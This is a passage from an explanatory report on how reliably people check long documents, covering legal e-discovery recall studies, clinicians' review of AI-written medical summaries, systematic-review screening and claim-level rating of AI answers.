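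Like raters of AI answers, these lawyers made many quick decisions about texts, and nobody could check those decisions without rereading the texts. But the lawyers judged the documents themselves, not answers about them. A legal reviewer does the most harm by missing a relevant document, because courts can penalize a party that leaves documents out, whereas a rater does the most harm by accepting a wrong answer. Lawyers therefore care a lot about recall, the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.

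Lawyers now also have to check legal research written by AI, which is closer to rating an answer than document review is. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it said yes. A lawyer can catch this kind of error without much reading by looking up the citation. Finding every relevant document in a company's files is harder because no index lists them.

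### What the lawyers thought they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The files held almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. They wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

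The lawyers had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with recall ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% across the 40 requests for which the researchers measured it. Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was useful, and they couldn't tell from the results how much they had missed. Similarly, raters who check only the statements in an answer miss what it leaves out.

The searches failed largely because people described the same thing in different words. The lawsuit concerned an accident, but some documents called it an "event", a "difficulty" or "what happened last week". The minutes of one meeting began with someone saying that everyone knew why they were there. The researchers found four other names in the files for one technical term, "trap correction", including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method". They stopped searching after more than 40 hours because they ran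 out of time.

Recall doesn't have to be this low. The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the lawyers could have found more by using broader searches and accepting more irrelevant results. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Cormack and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1998 study in which searchers using a tool that displayed relevant passages reached 80% recall in about two hours per topic. But overconfidence appeared again in a 2009 experiment, where most people thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents when their average recall was 7%.

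### Estimating what a search missed

Measuring recall requires an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of 400 documents from the whole collection would contain fewer than eight relevant ones on average. Blair and Maron instead sampled from parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find many relevant documents. The lawyers who judged these samples didn't know that the documents weren't search results.

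Suppose a search returns 500 documents, of which 400 are relevant. The researchers pick out 8,000 unretrieved documents that look promising and draw a random sample of 400 from them. The lawyers mark 80 of the 400, or 20%, as relevant. The search has therefore missed about 1,600 relevant documents among the 8,000, and

$$\text{recall} = \frac{400}{400 + 0.20 \times 8{,}000} = 20\%.$$

Sampling error alone gives a range of about 17% to 24%. True recall is probably lower than the estimate because more relevant documents may exist outside the 8,000, so Blair and Maron describe their recall figures as maximum values.

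The estimate also depends on the lawyers' labels. If 20 of the 80 documents they marked weren't relevant, the search missed only 1,200 and its recall was 25%. Blair and Maron tested for this by giving the lawyers some sets of documents several times, and found their judgments almost perfectly consistent. Later studies, with larger teams of reviewers, found much less consistency.

### A second reading of the same files

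About two years after the Verizon review, Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of five experienced reviewers judge 5,000 of the documents again, without seeing the original decisions. The table compares Team A's decisions with the original ones.

| | Team A: responsive | Team A: not responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Original review: responsive (488) | 238 | 250 |
| Original review: not responsive (4,512) | 971 | 3,541 |

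Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%. The two teams agreed with each other on 70%. But someone who marked all 5,000 documents as not responsive, without opening any, would have agreed with the original review on 90% of them. Team A picked out 49% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked responsive, and Team B picked out 54%.

Other reviews have produced similar disagreement. Barnett and Godjevac compared seven teams that had reviewed the same 28,000 documents. Any two teams agreed on 66 to 85% of them, but all seven agreed on only 43%.

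Agreement rates can't show which team was right, so Roitblat and colleagues asked Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and one of the paper's three authors, to settle the 1,487 disagreements between Teams A and B. His rulings and the decisions the teams had agreed on form a second answer key. Grossman and Cormack (2011) scored the teams against it in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*.

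| Team | Recall, original review as key | Precision, original review as key | Recall, second key | Precision, second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 20% | 77% | 61% |
| B | 54% | 18% | 84% | 56% |

Team A's precision triples under the second key, although none of its decisions changed. The original review found only 216 of the 955 documents that the second key counts as responsive, or 23%. That comparison is unfair to the original lawyers, because the second key treats anything the two new teams agreed on as correct. The original key is unfair to the new teams instead. A study that reports a reviewer's accuracy therefore needs to explain who wrote the answer key and what that person had read.

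Roitblat and colleagues also had two commercial software systems sort the whole collection. The systems' decisions matched the original review on about 83% of documents, more than either human team's did. Some of this lead arose because the systems marked fewer documents responsive, which brought them closer to the original lawyers' low rate. But their precision (27 and 29%) was also higher than the human teams', with similar recall. One system used the new teams' decisions, so it wasn't fully independent of human review. The result still suggests that a second human review of the collection would have reproduced the original decisions no better than the software did.

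### Reading everything or reading a selection

Grossman and Cormack compared the two approaches using data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event run by the US standards agency NIST. Participants received mock legal requests and 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, too many for any team to read. The search company H5 wrote many narrow queries and refined them by checking samples. A team from the University of Waterloo used software that ranked documents by their estimated chance of being relevant. People judged the highest-ranked documents, and the software learned from their labels.

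For comparison, the researchers used the judgments that law students and professional review lawyers had made for TREC on about 7,000 documents per request. From these, they estimated how well the same reviewers would have done on the full collection.

| Request | Recall, computer-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, computer-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
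| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The computer-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision was statistically significant, but their advantage in average recall was not.

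Reviewers can judge most documents correctly and still have precision as low as the 5% on the first request. Waterloo's results imply that only about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant to that request. With so few, manual reviewers who wrongly accepted about 4% of the irrelevant documents would judge about 96% of all documents correctly, but their precision would be 5%, or 19 irrelevant documents for every relevant one they accepted.

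Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 participating teams because they expected these to show the benefits of computer assistance. Cormack had also worked on Waterloo's entry. The study is therefore good evidence that computer-assisted review can beat manual review, but not that it usually does. The answer key also depended on the participants, because a senior lawyer ruled on a reviewer's decision only if a team appealed it. Mistakes that no team challenged stayed in the key.

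Researchers were still arguing about the value of human review a decade later. Grossman and Cormack (2021) alleged a material error in a 2020 article that found lawyers' review significantly improves the set of documents a party hands over. Keeling, Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), who co-wrote the article, defended its conclusion. The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as an improvement. Grossman and Cormack point to evidence that people who screen the software's selections raise precision but lower recall. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet also have a business interest in the question, because their consulting firm advises law firms on legal technology.

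### Carelessness or unclear relevance

Roitblat and colleagues describe two reasons why reviewers disagree. Tired or distracted reviewers make random mistakes. Reviewers may also set different thresholds for relevance, since lawyers read a request more broadly or more narrowly depending on the opponent and the risks. Better attention would fix the random mistakes but not the differences in threshold.

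In their 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but the senior lawyers had ruled responsive. They judged 65% plainly responsive, another 31% responsive under the written guidelines, and only 4% debatable. In one of the plain cases, a reviewer had rejected an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues, although the document request named fantasy football. Grossman and Cormack also count an Enron employee's mention of "shredding" until 11 a.m. as obviously about destroying documents, which is less convincing because the word is also slang for snowboarding.

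In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) extended this work to all seven TREC requests. They examined samples of the reviewers' decisions that senior lawyers had overturned. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, clearly wrong in about 5%, and debatable in about 5%. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

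They also used a game to show that disagreement doesn't rule out a correct answer. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in the field, were shown 25 drawings of the letter T and had to pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Some pairs of players agreed on only 12% of the letters, although measuring would have settled every case. Two players marked no letters, so they agreed perfectly, but they were right about only 64%.

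The estimate of 5% debatable documents is probably too low for document review in general. The sample included only successful appeals, and teams are more likely to win an appeal over an obvious mistake than over a borderline call. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents. She later reconsidered 10 of her rulings that Cormack had disputed or found debatable. Without seeing her earlier decisions, she confirmed five, reversed three and called two debatable. These were some of her hardest cases, so they don't show how often she was wrong overall.

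The Verizon data suggest that random mistakes aren't the whole explanation there. Of the 4,512 documents that the original lawyers had rejected, Team A marked 21.5% as responsive and Team B 26.0%. If these had all been independent slips, spread evenly over the documents, both teams would have marked the same document about

$$4{,}512 \times 0.215 \times 0.260 \approx 253$$

times. In fact, they both marked 428. The two teams must have responded to something in those documents, but the counts don't show whether the original lawyers overlooked it or read the government's request more narrowly.

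The TREC reviewers worked from a senior lawyer's written guidelines, which settled many questions about which documents counted as relevant. This may be why carelessness explains so much of their disagreement. Raters of AI answers are in a similar position when their instructions define exactly what counts as support. Without that definition, two careful raters can read the whole source and still disagree.

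### Judging from an excerpt

Reviewers could save time by reading only part of each document. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments. In one, people took 24 seconds to judge a summary and 61 seconds to judge a full document. In the other, they took 15.5 and 49 seconds. At the second experiment's speeds, a reviewer can judge about 232 summaries or 73 full documents in an hour. If relevant documents are equally common in both sets, the reviewer will find more of them with summaries, even after missing half of those the full text would have revealed.

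In the first experiment, judgments from summaries were almost as accurate as judgments from full texts. In the second, people were less likely to call a document relevant when they saw only a summary, so reviewers who read summaries are faster but may miss more of the relevant documents among those they review.

Zhang and colleagues went further and tested single sentences in a simulation. Their software, like Waterloo's, repeatedly chose the document most likely to be relevant, obtained a judgment and learned from it. Judging one sentence per document instead of the full text did not meaningfully reduce recall for the same number of judgments. But no people took part, and the simulated reviewer followed labels prepared in advance, some produced by machine learning. The simulation also counted a relevant document as found once any part of it was shown, whereas a real reviewer might see the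 right sentence and still reject the document.

A later experiment with 50 people, reported in *Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (2018), supports the approach. Participants had an hour to find as many relevant documents as they could, and they found significantly more when the system displayed short excerpts instead of full documents. Zhang's thesis, *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2019), describes the same experiment and specifies that the excerpts were a paragraph long.

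Excerpts work well in legal document review because one passage can make a document relevant, and the review software looks for that passage. Excerpts would help a rater less with answer B, because no single paragraph can show that the director's warning is missing from the housing report.

In *A System for Efficient High-Recall Retrieval*, Abualsaud, Ghelani and colleagues (2018) report that participants found the largest number of relevant documents when the system restricted what they could do. Letting them write their own searches didn't help, and by some measures they did worse, but a majority still preferred a more flexible version.

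## What does medical review show about checking against long records?

About one in five patients arrives at the hospital with a medical record as long as *Moby-Dick*, or roughly 206,000 words, according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). Reading that much takes more than 14 hours at average speed. Hospitals have begun using language models to summarize such records, and doctors have to judge whether the summaries are right. Medical researchers do something closer to legal document review when they sort through thousands of studies to find those relevant to a question.

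### Ten minutes with a few notes

The PDSQI-9 is a form for rating AI-written summaries of patients' notes. Doctors score nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations to test the form. They saw all the notes the model had summarized, but there were only three to five per patient. The notes had a median length of 2,971 words, less than 2% of the length of *Moby-Dick*.

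The median evaluation took 10.9 minutes for junior physicians and 9.8 minutes for senior ones, including reading. The notes and summary together totaled about 3,300 words, which would take 14 minutes to read at average speed, so the physicians probably skimmed even though the source was short. This comparison is rough because medians don't combine exactly, and doctors may know which parts of a note they can skip.

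Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 means perfect consistency. That figure describes the average of several raters' scores, which is steadier than any one rater's. For a single rater, the equivalent is

$$\frac{R}{k - (k - 1)R},$$

where *R* is the published figure and *k* is the number of raters. With the five junior physicians who did most of the work, this gives 0.57 overall but only 0.43 for accuracy and 0.43 for thoroughness. The accuracy figure may be low partly because most summaries scored near the top, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

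Those high scores are odd, because the developers had told the models to put errors into many of the summaries. Half of the summaries came from two weaker models that received only such instructions, yet the median accuracy score was 5 out of 5. Either the models made fewer errors than intended or the physicians missed some, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Longer notes tended to receive lower scores for thoroughness (a correlation of -0.31) and more disagreement about those scores (0.26). Both correlations are modest, but all the notes were short by hospital standards.

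Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave language models the same notes, summaries and form. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. Each evaluation cost about five cents and took 22 seconds, compared with roughly 600 seconds for a physician. On 40 test summaries, the model's median score over seven runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the median physician score. When the two differed, the model's score was usually a point higher.

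This is good evidence that the model could stand in for these physicians, but not that it catches errors. If the physicians missed a false statement, a model that also missed it would have agreed with them more than one that caught it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such systems, recommends them for routine monitoring at scale, not as a replacement for clinicians' review.

### Single statements against a searchable record

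*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gave clinicians much more to search. The researchers split discharge summaries for 100 patients from a Boston hospital, some written by doctors and some by a model, into 13,290 statements. Clinicians labeled each statement as supported by the patient's record, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed.

The clinicians could search every note in the dataset except the final discharge summary, but the dataset lacked outpatient notes and most notes from outside intensive care. Three of the 25 clinicians labeled each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label and more than five hours per patient for each clinician.

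Three clinicians labelled each individual claim from AI-written summaries, and any two of them chose the same label 88.5% of the time. For claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", that figure fell to 34.0%. Part of the drop comes from how agreement is counted, because when one clinician chooses "not supported" and the other two agree on another label, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%.

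The published numbers also show roughly how often all three clinicians chose "not supported". Let *u* be that share and *d* the share of statements on which all three chose different labels. The average agreement between pairs is then

$$A = u + \frac{1 - u - d}{3}.$$

The three clinicians each chose a different label for 478 statements. Only three labels were available, so one clinician must have chosen "not supported" each time. At least one clinician chose that label for 3,402 statements in all, so *d* is about 14%. *A* was between 31% and 34%, depending on the type of text, so *u* is about 4 to 8%. When one clinician marked a statement as not supported, at least one of the other two almost always disagreed.

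Some of these disagreements were only about whether the record partly supported a statement or didn't mention it. But others could have come from one clinician finding a note that the other two missed. Chung and colleagues used the majority label as the correct answer and had further physicians review only the statements that all three clinicians labeled differently. A clinician who found the one nurse's note that contradicted a summary would therefore have been outvoted by two colleagues who hadn't seen it.

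The team's automated checker, also called VeriFact, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each statement and uses a Llama 3.1 model to choose a label. On AI-written summaries, its best versions matched the final clinician label for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of full sentences. Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician.

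That comparison is unfair to the clinicians because the 88.5% is for claims, not sentences, and measures how often one clinician agreed with another, not with the majority. Leaving aside three-way splits, clinicians who agree with each other at rate *A* match the majority at rate (1 + *A*)/2, which gives 94% for claims and 92% for sentences. These figures slightly favor the clinicians, because each clinician's vote helped decide the majority. VeriFact probably did about as well as a clinician on sentences and may have done worse on claims.

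### Discharge summaries rated with and without the notes

After a hospital stay, a patient's next doctor may depend on the discharge summary, a short account of what happened there. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared summaries by physicians and by GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays. Fourteen hospital physicians, two per stay, checked both versions for errors against all the notes from before discharge. The researchers chose stays of three to six days, partly to limit how much the reviewers had to read.

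The AI versions averaged 2.91 errors, and the physicians' versions averaged 1.82. But when these 14 physicians and eight doctors from outside the hospital rated overall quality, the scores were nearly the same (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5), and they did not significantly prefer either version. The AI versions were more concise and coherent but less complete. A developer who collected only preference labels would have missed that the AI summaries had 60% more errors. The reviewers may still have been reasonable, since they rated the potential for harm as low for both versions, though higher for the AI's.

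In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison at a Dutch hospital, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight clinicians without access to the full record rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median correctness score was 5 out of 5 for both the AI-generated and physician-written summaries, and agreement on correctness was above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians reported no invented information.

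| Study | What raters could check against | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9 study | The three to five notes given to the model | Whole summaries |
| Chung and colleagues | All notes in the dataset except the discharge summary | One statement at a time |
| Williams and colleagues | All notes from a short stay, up to 31,000 tokens | Whole summaries, with each error listed |
| Mehri and colleagues | Only the other summary of the same stay | Whole summaries |

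The Dutch raters could notice where the two summaries conflicted, but they had no way to check a plausible made-up detail in one if the other didn't mention the subject. Their high agreement therefore shows that the summaries looked right to several doctors. Mehri and colleagues point out that a family doctor who receives a discharge summary is often in the same position. The study is therefore a realistic test of trust but a much weaker test of faithfulness.

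In the study by Williams and colleagues, the reviewers had the notes and found about one invented statement for every four AI summaries, plus nearly one other inaccuracy per summary. The two studies used different models, hospitals and languages, and the Dutch summaries were short, so access to the notes may not explain the whole difference.

### The missing allergy

Williams and colleagues' reviewers found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary, of which 1.75 were omissions. Across both versions, omissions also made up 10 of the 11 errors that reviewers scored as having the potential for permanent harm or worse. Models also leave things out when there is less to read. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports both omissions and invented information in AI summaries of 100 emergency visits.

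Suppose a patient's record runs to 200,000 words. According to a note from four years ago, the patient developed hives and a swollen throat after taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A first summary wrongly lists a codeine allergy. A rater can search the record for "codeine" and see that nothing supports the claim.

A second summary gives the patient's diagnoses and current drugs correctly but doesn't mention allergies. Every statement in it is true, so a statement-by-statement check would give it a perfect score. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can't detect omissions. Their clinicians couldn't either, because they saw only isolated statements, not the whole summary. A rater who opened the record at a random page and read for 10 minutes would cover about 1.2% of it and have roughly a 1.2% chance of reaching the amoxicillin note.

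Searching is faster, but the rater has to know what to search for:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{think to look}) \times P(\text{find the note, having looked}).$$

The first probability is close to 1 for the false codeine claim if the rater checks each statement, because the claim names the subject. For the omission, the rater has to think of the subject without a prompt. A doctor would probably think of allergies, since missing one can kill a patient.

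The search could still fail. The note describes hives and swelling but never uses the word "allergy", while 40 later notes might contain the phrase "no known drug allergies", copied from one to the next. A search for "allergy" would return those 40 notes and miss the one describing the reaction, and the rater could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report. If 90% of doctors think to look and half of those find the note, 45% catch the omission. For something less routine, such as a spot on an old lung scan that nobody followed up, perhaps 10% would think to look. If half of those found it, 5% would catch the omission.

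### What medical knowledge can replace

Medical training lets a rater reject some statements without opening the record. According to one claim in Chung and colleagues' data, a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, but a doctor knows that this test can't show that. In another AI summary, a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous reaction to infection. This is medically plausible, but the nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure, so a rater would have to check the record to find the mistake.

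Doctors also know from their training what a summary should contain. Mehri and colleagues' raters, who didn't have the patients' records, gave 20 AI summaries very low scores for completeness, most often because the course of the illness or the plan for further care was missing. They weren't relying on knowledge alone, since they could also compare each summary with the physician's version. A doctor would be much less likely to notice that an unusual fact about one patient was missing.

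Clinical experience doesn't automatically make someone a good rater. Eight of Williams and colleagues' reviewers, all fully qualified physicians, needed retraining after practicing on two cases. In the PDSQI-9 study, junior and senior physicians gave similar scores, though that comparison covered only 48 summaries.

Doctors are better placed to check an AI's draft note about an appointment they have just held, because they can compare it with their memory. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft. The review warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch even then.

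AI systems also draft replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world trials used few of these drafts and edited nearly all the ones they sent. The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors they caught, since a doctor might rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose in the next line. A study could measure this by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many remain in the replies sent.

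### Screening studies for systematic reviews

Systematic reviews try to find every study that bears on a medical question. Researchers first screen titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full and extract data such as sample sizes and results. A later reader can check a miscopied number against the paper, but the finished review may contain no trace of a relevant study that researchers discarded by mistake. Researchers measure these omissions by sensitivity, another name for recall.

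*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomized trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which single reviewers missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.9% for pairs. If two reviewers each miss 13.4% of studies independently, both will miss the same study 1.8% of the time. That rate falls within the confidence interval, so the reviewers' mistakes may have been close to independent. Using one reviewer instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%.

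A second reviewer helps this much when a study stays in if either reviewer wants to keep it. Raters of AI answers could use a similar rule and reject an answer if either of two raters objects. If two raters like the hurried one in the earlier example made independent mistakes, this rule would cut the false acceptance rate from 70% to 49%, but it would also raise the share of right answers rejected from 5% to about 10%. A majority vote of three such raters would raise the false acceptance rate.

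Reviewers working alone vary widely in how many relevant studies they find. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites studies in which individual reviewers found between 47% and 90% of relevant studies, while pairs missed at most about 1%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* describes an earlier analysis in which single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. It also cites one project in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none.

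Cochrane, an organization that publishes health reviews, considers two reviewers essential for the final decision on a full paper. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, it accepts one reviewer for titles and abstracts when two aren't feasible. This saves time at the stage where most of the reading happens, but if that reviewer wrongly rejects a study, two reviewers never get to check the full paper.

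Screeners may need less expertise than one might expect. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a trained online crowd screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The crowd had practiced on only five records, yet it found a similar share to the single reviewers in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial. However, an abstract is short enough to read in full, and experts had already written the criteria the crowd applied.

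An AI platform did about as well on a much smaller set. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, it kept 107 of the 119 abstracts that human reviewers had kept. It also kept 17 of the 41 they had excluded, a false acceptance rate of 41%. The platform was scored as if the human decisions were correct, but the reviewers had disagreed on 22 of the 160 abstracts, and another researcher settled those cases. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* that researchers usually test automated screening against human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Some of the platform's 29 apparent errors may therefore have been correct decisions.

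## Does dividing the work make judgments more reliable?

A rater who gives one verdict on a long answer has to weigh dozens of statements at once. Researchers can divide this work by having raters judge each statement separately, as clinicians did with discharge summaries in a study by Chung and colleagues. They can also reduce the reading by hiring people who already know the source.

### One mark for each statement

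In claim-level rating, a person or a program first splits the answer into small statements. A rater then marks each one 1 if the source supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's score is the average of the marks:

$$F = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of statements and $F_i$ is the mark for statement $i$. Suppose three raters judge answer B about the housing agency this way:

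| Statement in answer B | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The director warned of the shortfall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The warning came a year earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The average score is 58%, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the three scores, is about 12 points. The developer can also see from the marks that the raters disagree only about whether the director gave a warning. If the raters had scored the whole answer 6, 6 and 8 out of 10, the developer would have had to guess what they disagreed about.

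The score depends on how the answer is split into statements. If the warning and its date counted as one statement, rater 1's score for answer B would be 67% instead of 50%. Padding the answer with six more obvious facts from the report would also raise that score, to 80%, even though the invented warning would still be there.

### Less spread between raters

Krishna and colleagues surveyed research on long summaries and found 44 papers that included human evaluation. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of these papers and judged smaller units in only six. Just 12 of the 44 papers reported inter-rater agreement.

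Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods by collecting both kinds of rating for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Each summary had three raters per method. The researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation for the claim-level ratings, so a typical unit was a clause. The table gives the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale.

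| Summaries | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The last row covers summaries from models that the researchers prevented from copying long runs of words. Claim-level rating helped less for these summaries, perhaps because raters have to interpret a paraphrase, which is harder than confirming copied text.

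A smaller spread lets researchers compare systems with fewer ratings, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are more accurate. Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a rater judges each of $n$ statements wrongly with probability $e$, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the rater's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

If a rater misjudges each statement independently 10% of the time, the share of statements misjudged has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for an answer split into five statements and 7 points for one split into 20. The spread is smaller with 20 statements because the errors average out, even though the rater is no more careful.

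The two methods also had different raters, for both the stories and the biomedical summaries. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier project. For the claim-level ratings, they hired new freelancers who scored at least 85% on a test with planted errors, and showed them highlighted passages from the source. Some of the difference in spread could therefore come from the raters or the highlights. Krishna and colleagues measured the 93% accuracy on planted errors for claim-level rating only, so it can't show that whole-summary rating is worse.

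Selecting good raters mattered. On the planted-error test, where guessing would give 50%, Mechanical Turk workers with a special qualification and high approval ratings scored 62%, while the freelancers scored about 90%.

### Rating half the statements

Claim-level rating takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues checked what would happen if raters judged only some of the statements. They drew a different random subset of the completed ratings for each rater. With half the statements, the rank correlation with the full ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means 89 to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. These figures are somewhat inflated because the half ratings are part of the full ratings.

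The spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. The formula above predicts about 41%, since halving $n$ multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$. For the biomedical papers, raters who judged at most 30% of the statements disagreed more than raters who scored whole summaries.

Having each rater judge only half of an answer is riskier when errors are rare. Suppose an answer has 20 statements and one is invented. A rater who sees a random half has a 50% chance of not seeing it. With three raters, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them sees it and a 50% chance that at most one does. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that the systems of the time made many errors. The problem matters more for a model like Claude 3 Opus, because 91% of its statements are faithful.

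### When one error should fail the answer

Even when raters check every statement, averaging their marks can make a serious error look small. If one statement in a 20-statement summary of a patient's record is an invented allergy, the summary still scores 95%. A stricter rule takes the lowest mark instead of the average, so one unsupported statement fails the whole summary. But this rule magnifies raters' mistakes. If raters wrongly reject 5% of supported statements, a perfect 20-statement summary passes only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$).

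When people give a summary a single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful", they may not be applying the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this on four collections of summaries with such verdicts. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human verdicts with the average and with the minimum of the models' marks. The average matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

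The differences were often small, and the models were imperfect judges. The weakest disagreed with a human checker on up to 29% of sentences. More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. In one collection, these made up 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. A person checked 28 of the rejected sentences against the source and found 22 unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues note that the collections had used different rating procedures and that their labels were later converted to a common form, so some raters may not have been trying to apply the strict rule. Still, a developer who trains on such labels shouldn't assume that "faithful" means free of errors.

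### Correctness, relevance and risks

Faithfulness suits claim-level rating because a rater can often check one statement at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the method also works for other qualities. The study used 100 questions from patients, each with an answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, in randomized batches, with three physicians per answer. Because the same people used both methods, differences between raters are less of a concern than in Krishna and colleagues' experiment.

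The table shows the physicians' agreement, measured with a version of kappa. The sentence-level column has two figures because the researchers compared the sentence ratings directly and also combined them into a verdict on each answer.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

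Rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness but sharply reduced it on relevance. A background sentence may look irrelevant on its own but still help answer the question. Agreement about risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because raters have to think of warnings the answer should have included, which is similar to noticing a missing allergy.

Even the agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because this version of kappa assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of options, not on how often raters choose each one. If every physician independently called 97% of sentences correct, two physicians would agree on about 94% of them by chance. With three options, that gives a kappa of about 0.91, even if the two never agreed on which sentences were wrong.

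The method also changed which answers scored highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physician-written answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that whole-answer raters marked down the physicians' answers for being short. If so, sentence-level rating reduces length bias. But the scores also fit another explanation. Some raters may have treated a missing detail as a fault in correctness, and sentence-level rating would hide that fault.

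Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, while rating six sentences took 460. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. These answers were only about a paragraph long, and the physicians judged them against medical knowledge, not a long source. With a 200,000-word record, raters would spend most of their time searching, and dividing the answer wouldn't give them less text to search.

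### Readers who already know the source

The readers in Kim and colleagues' study avoided much of this burden because they already knew the books. GPT-4 split 130 summaries of the 26 books into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the book and had to give reasons for their judgments, with quotations where possible. The work cost about $5,200, or $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim.

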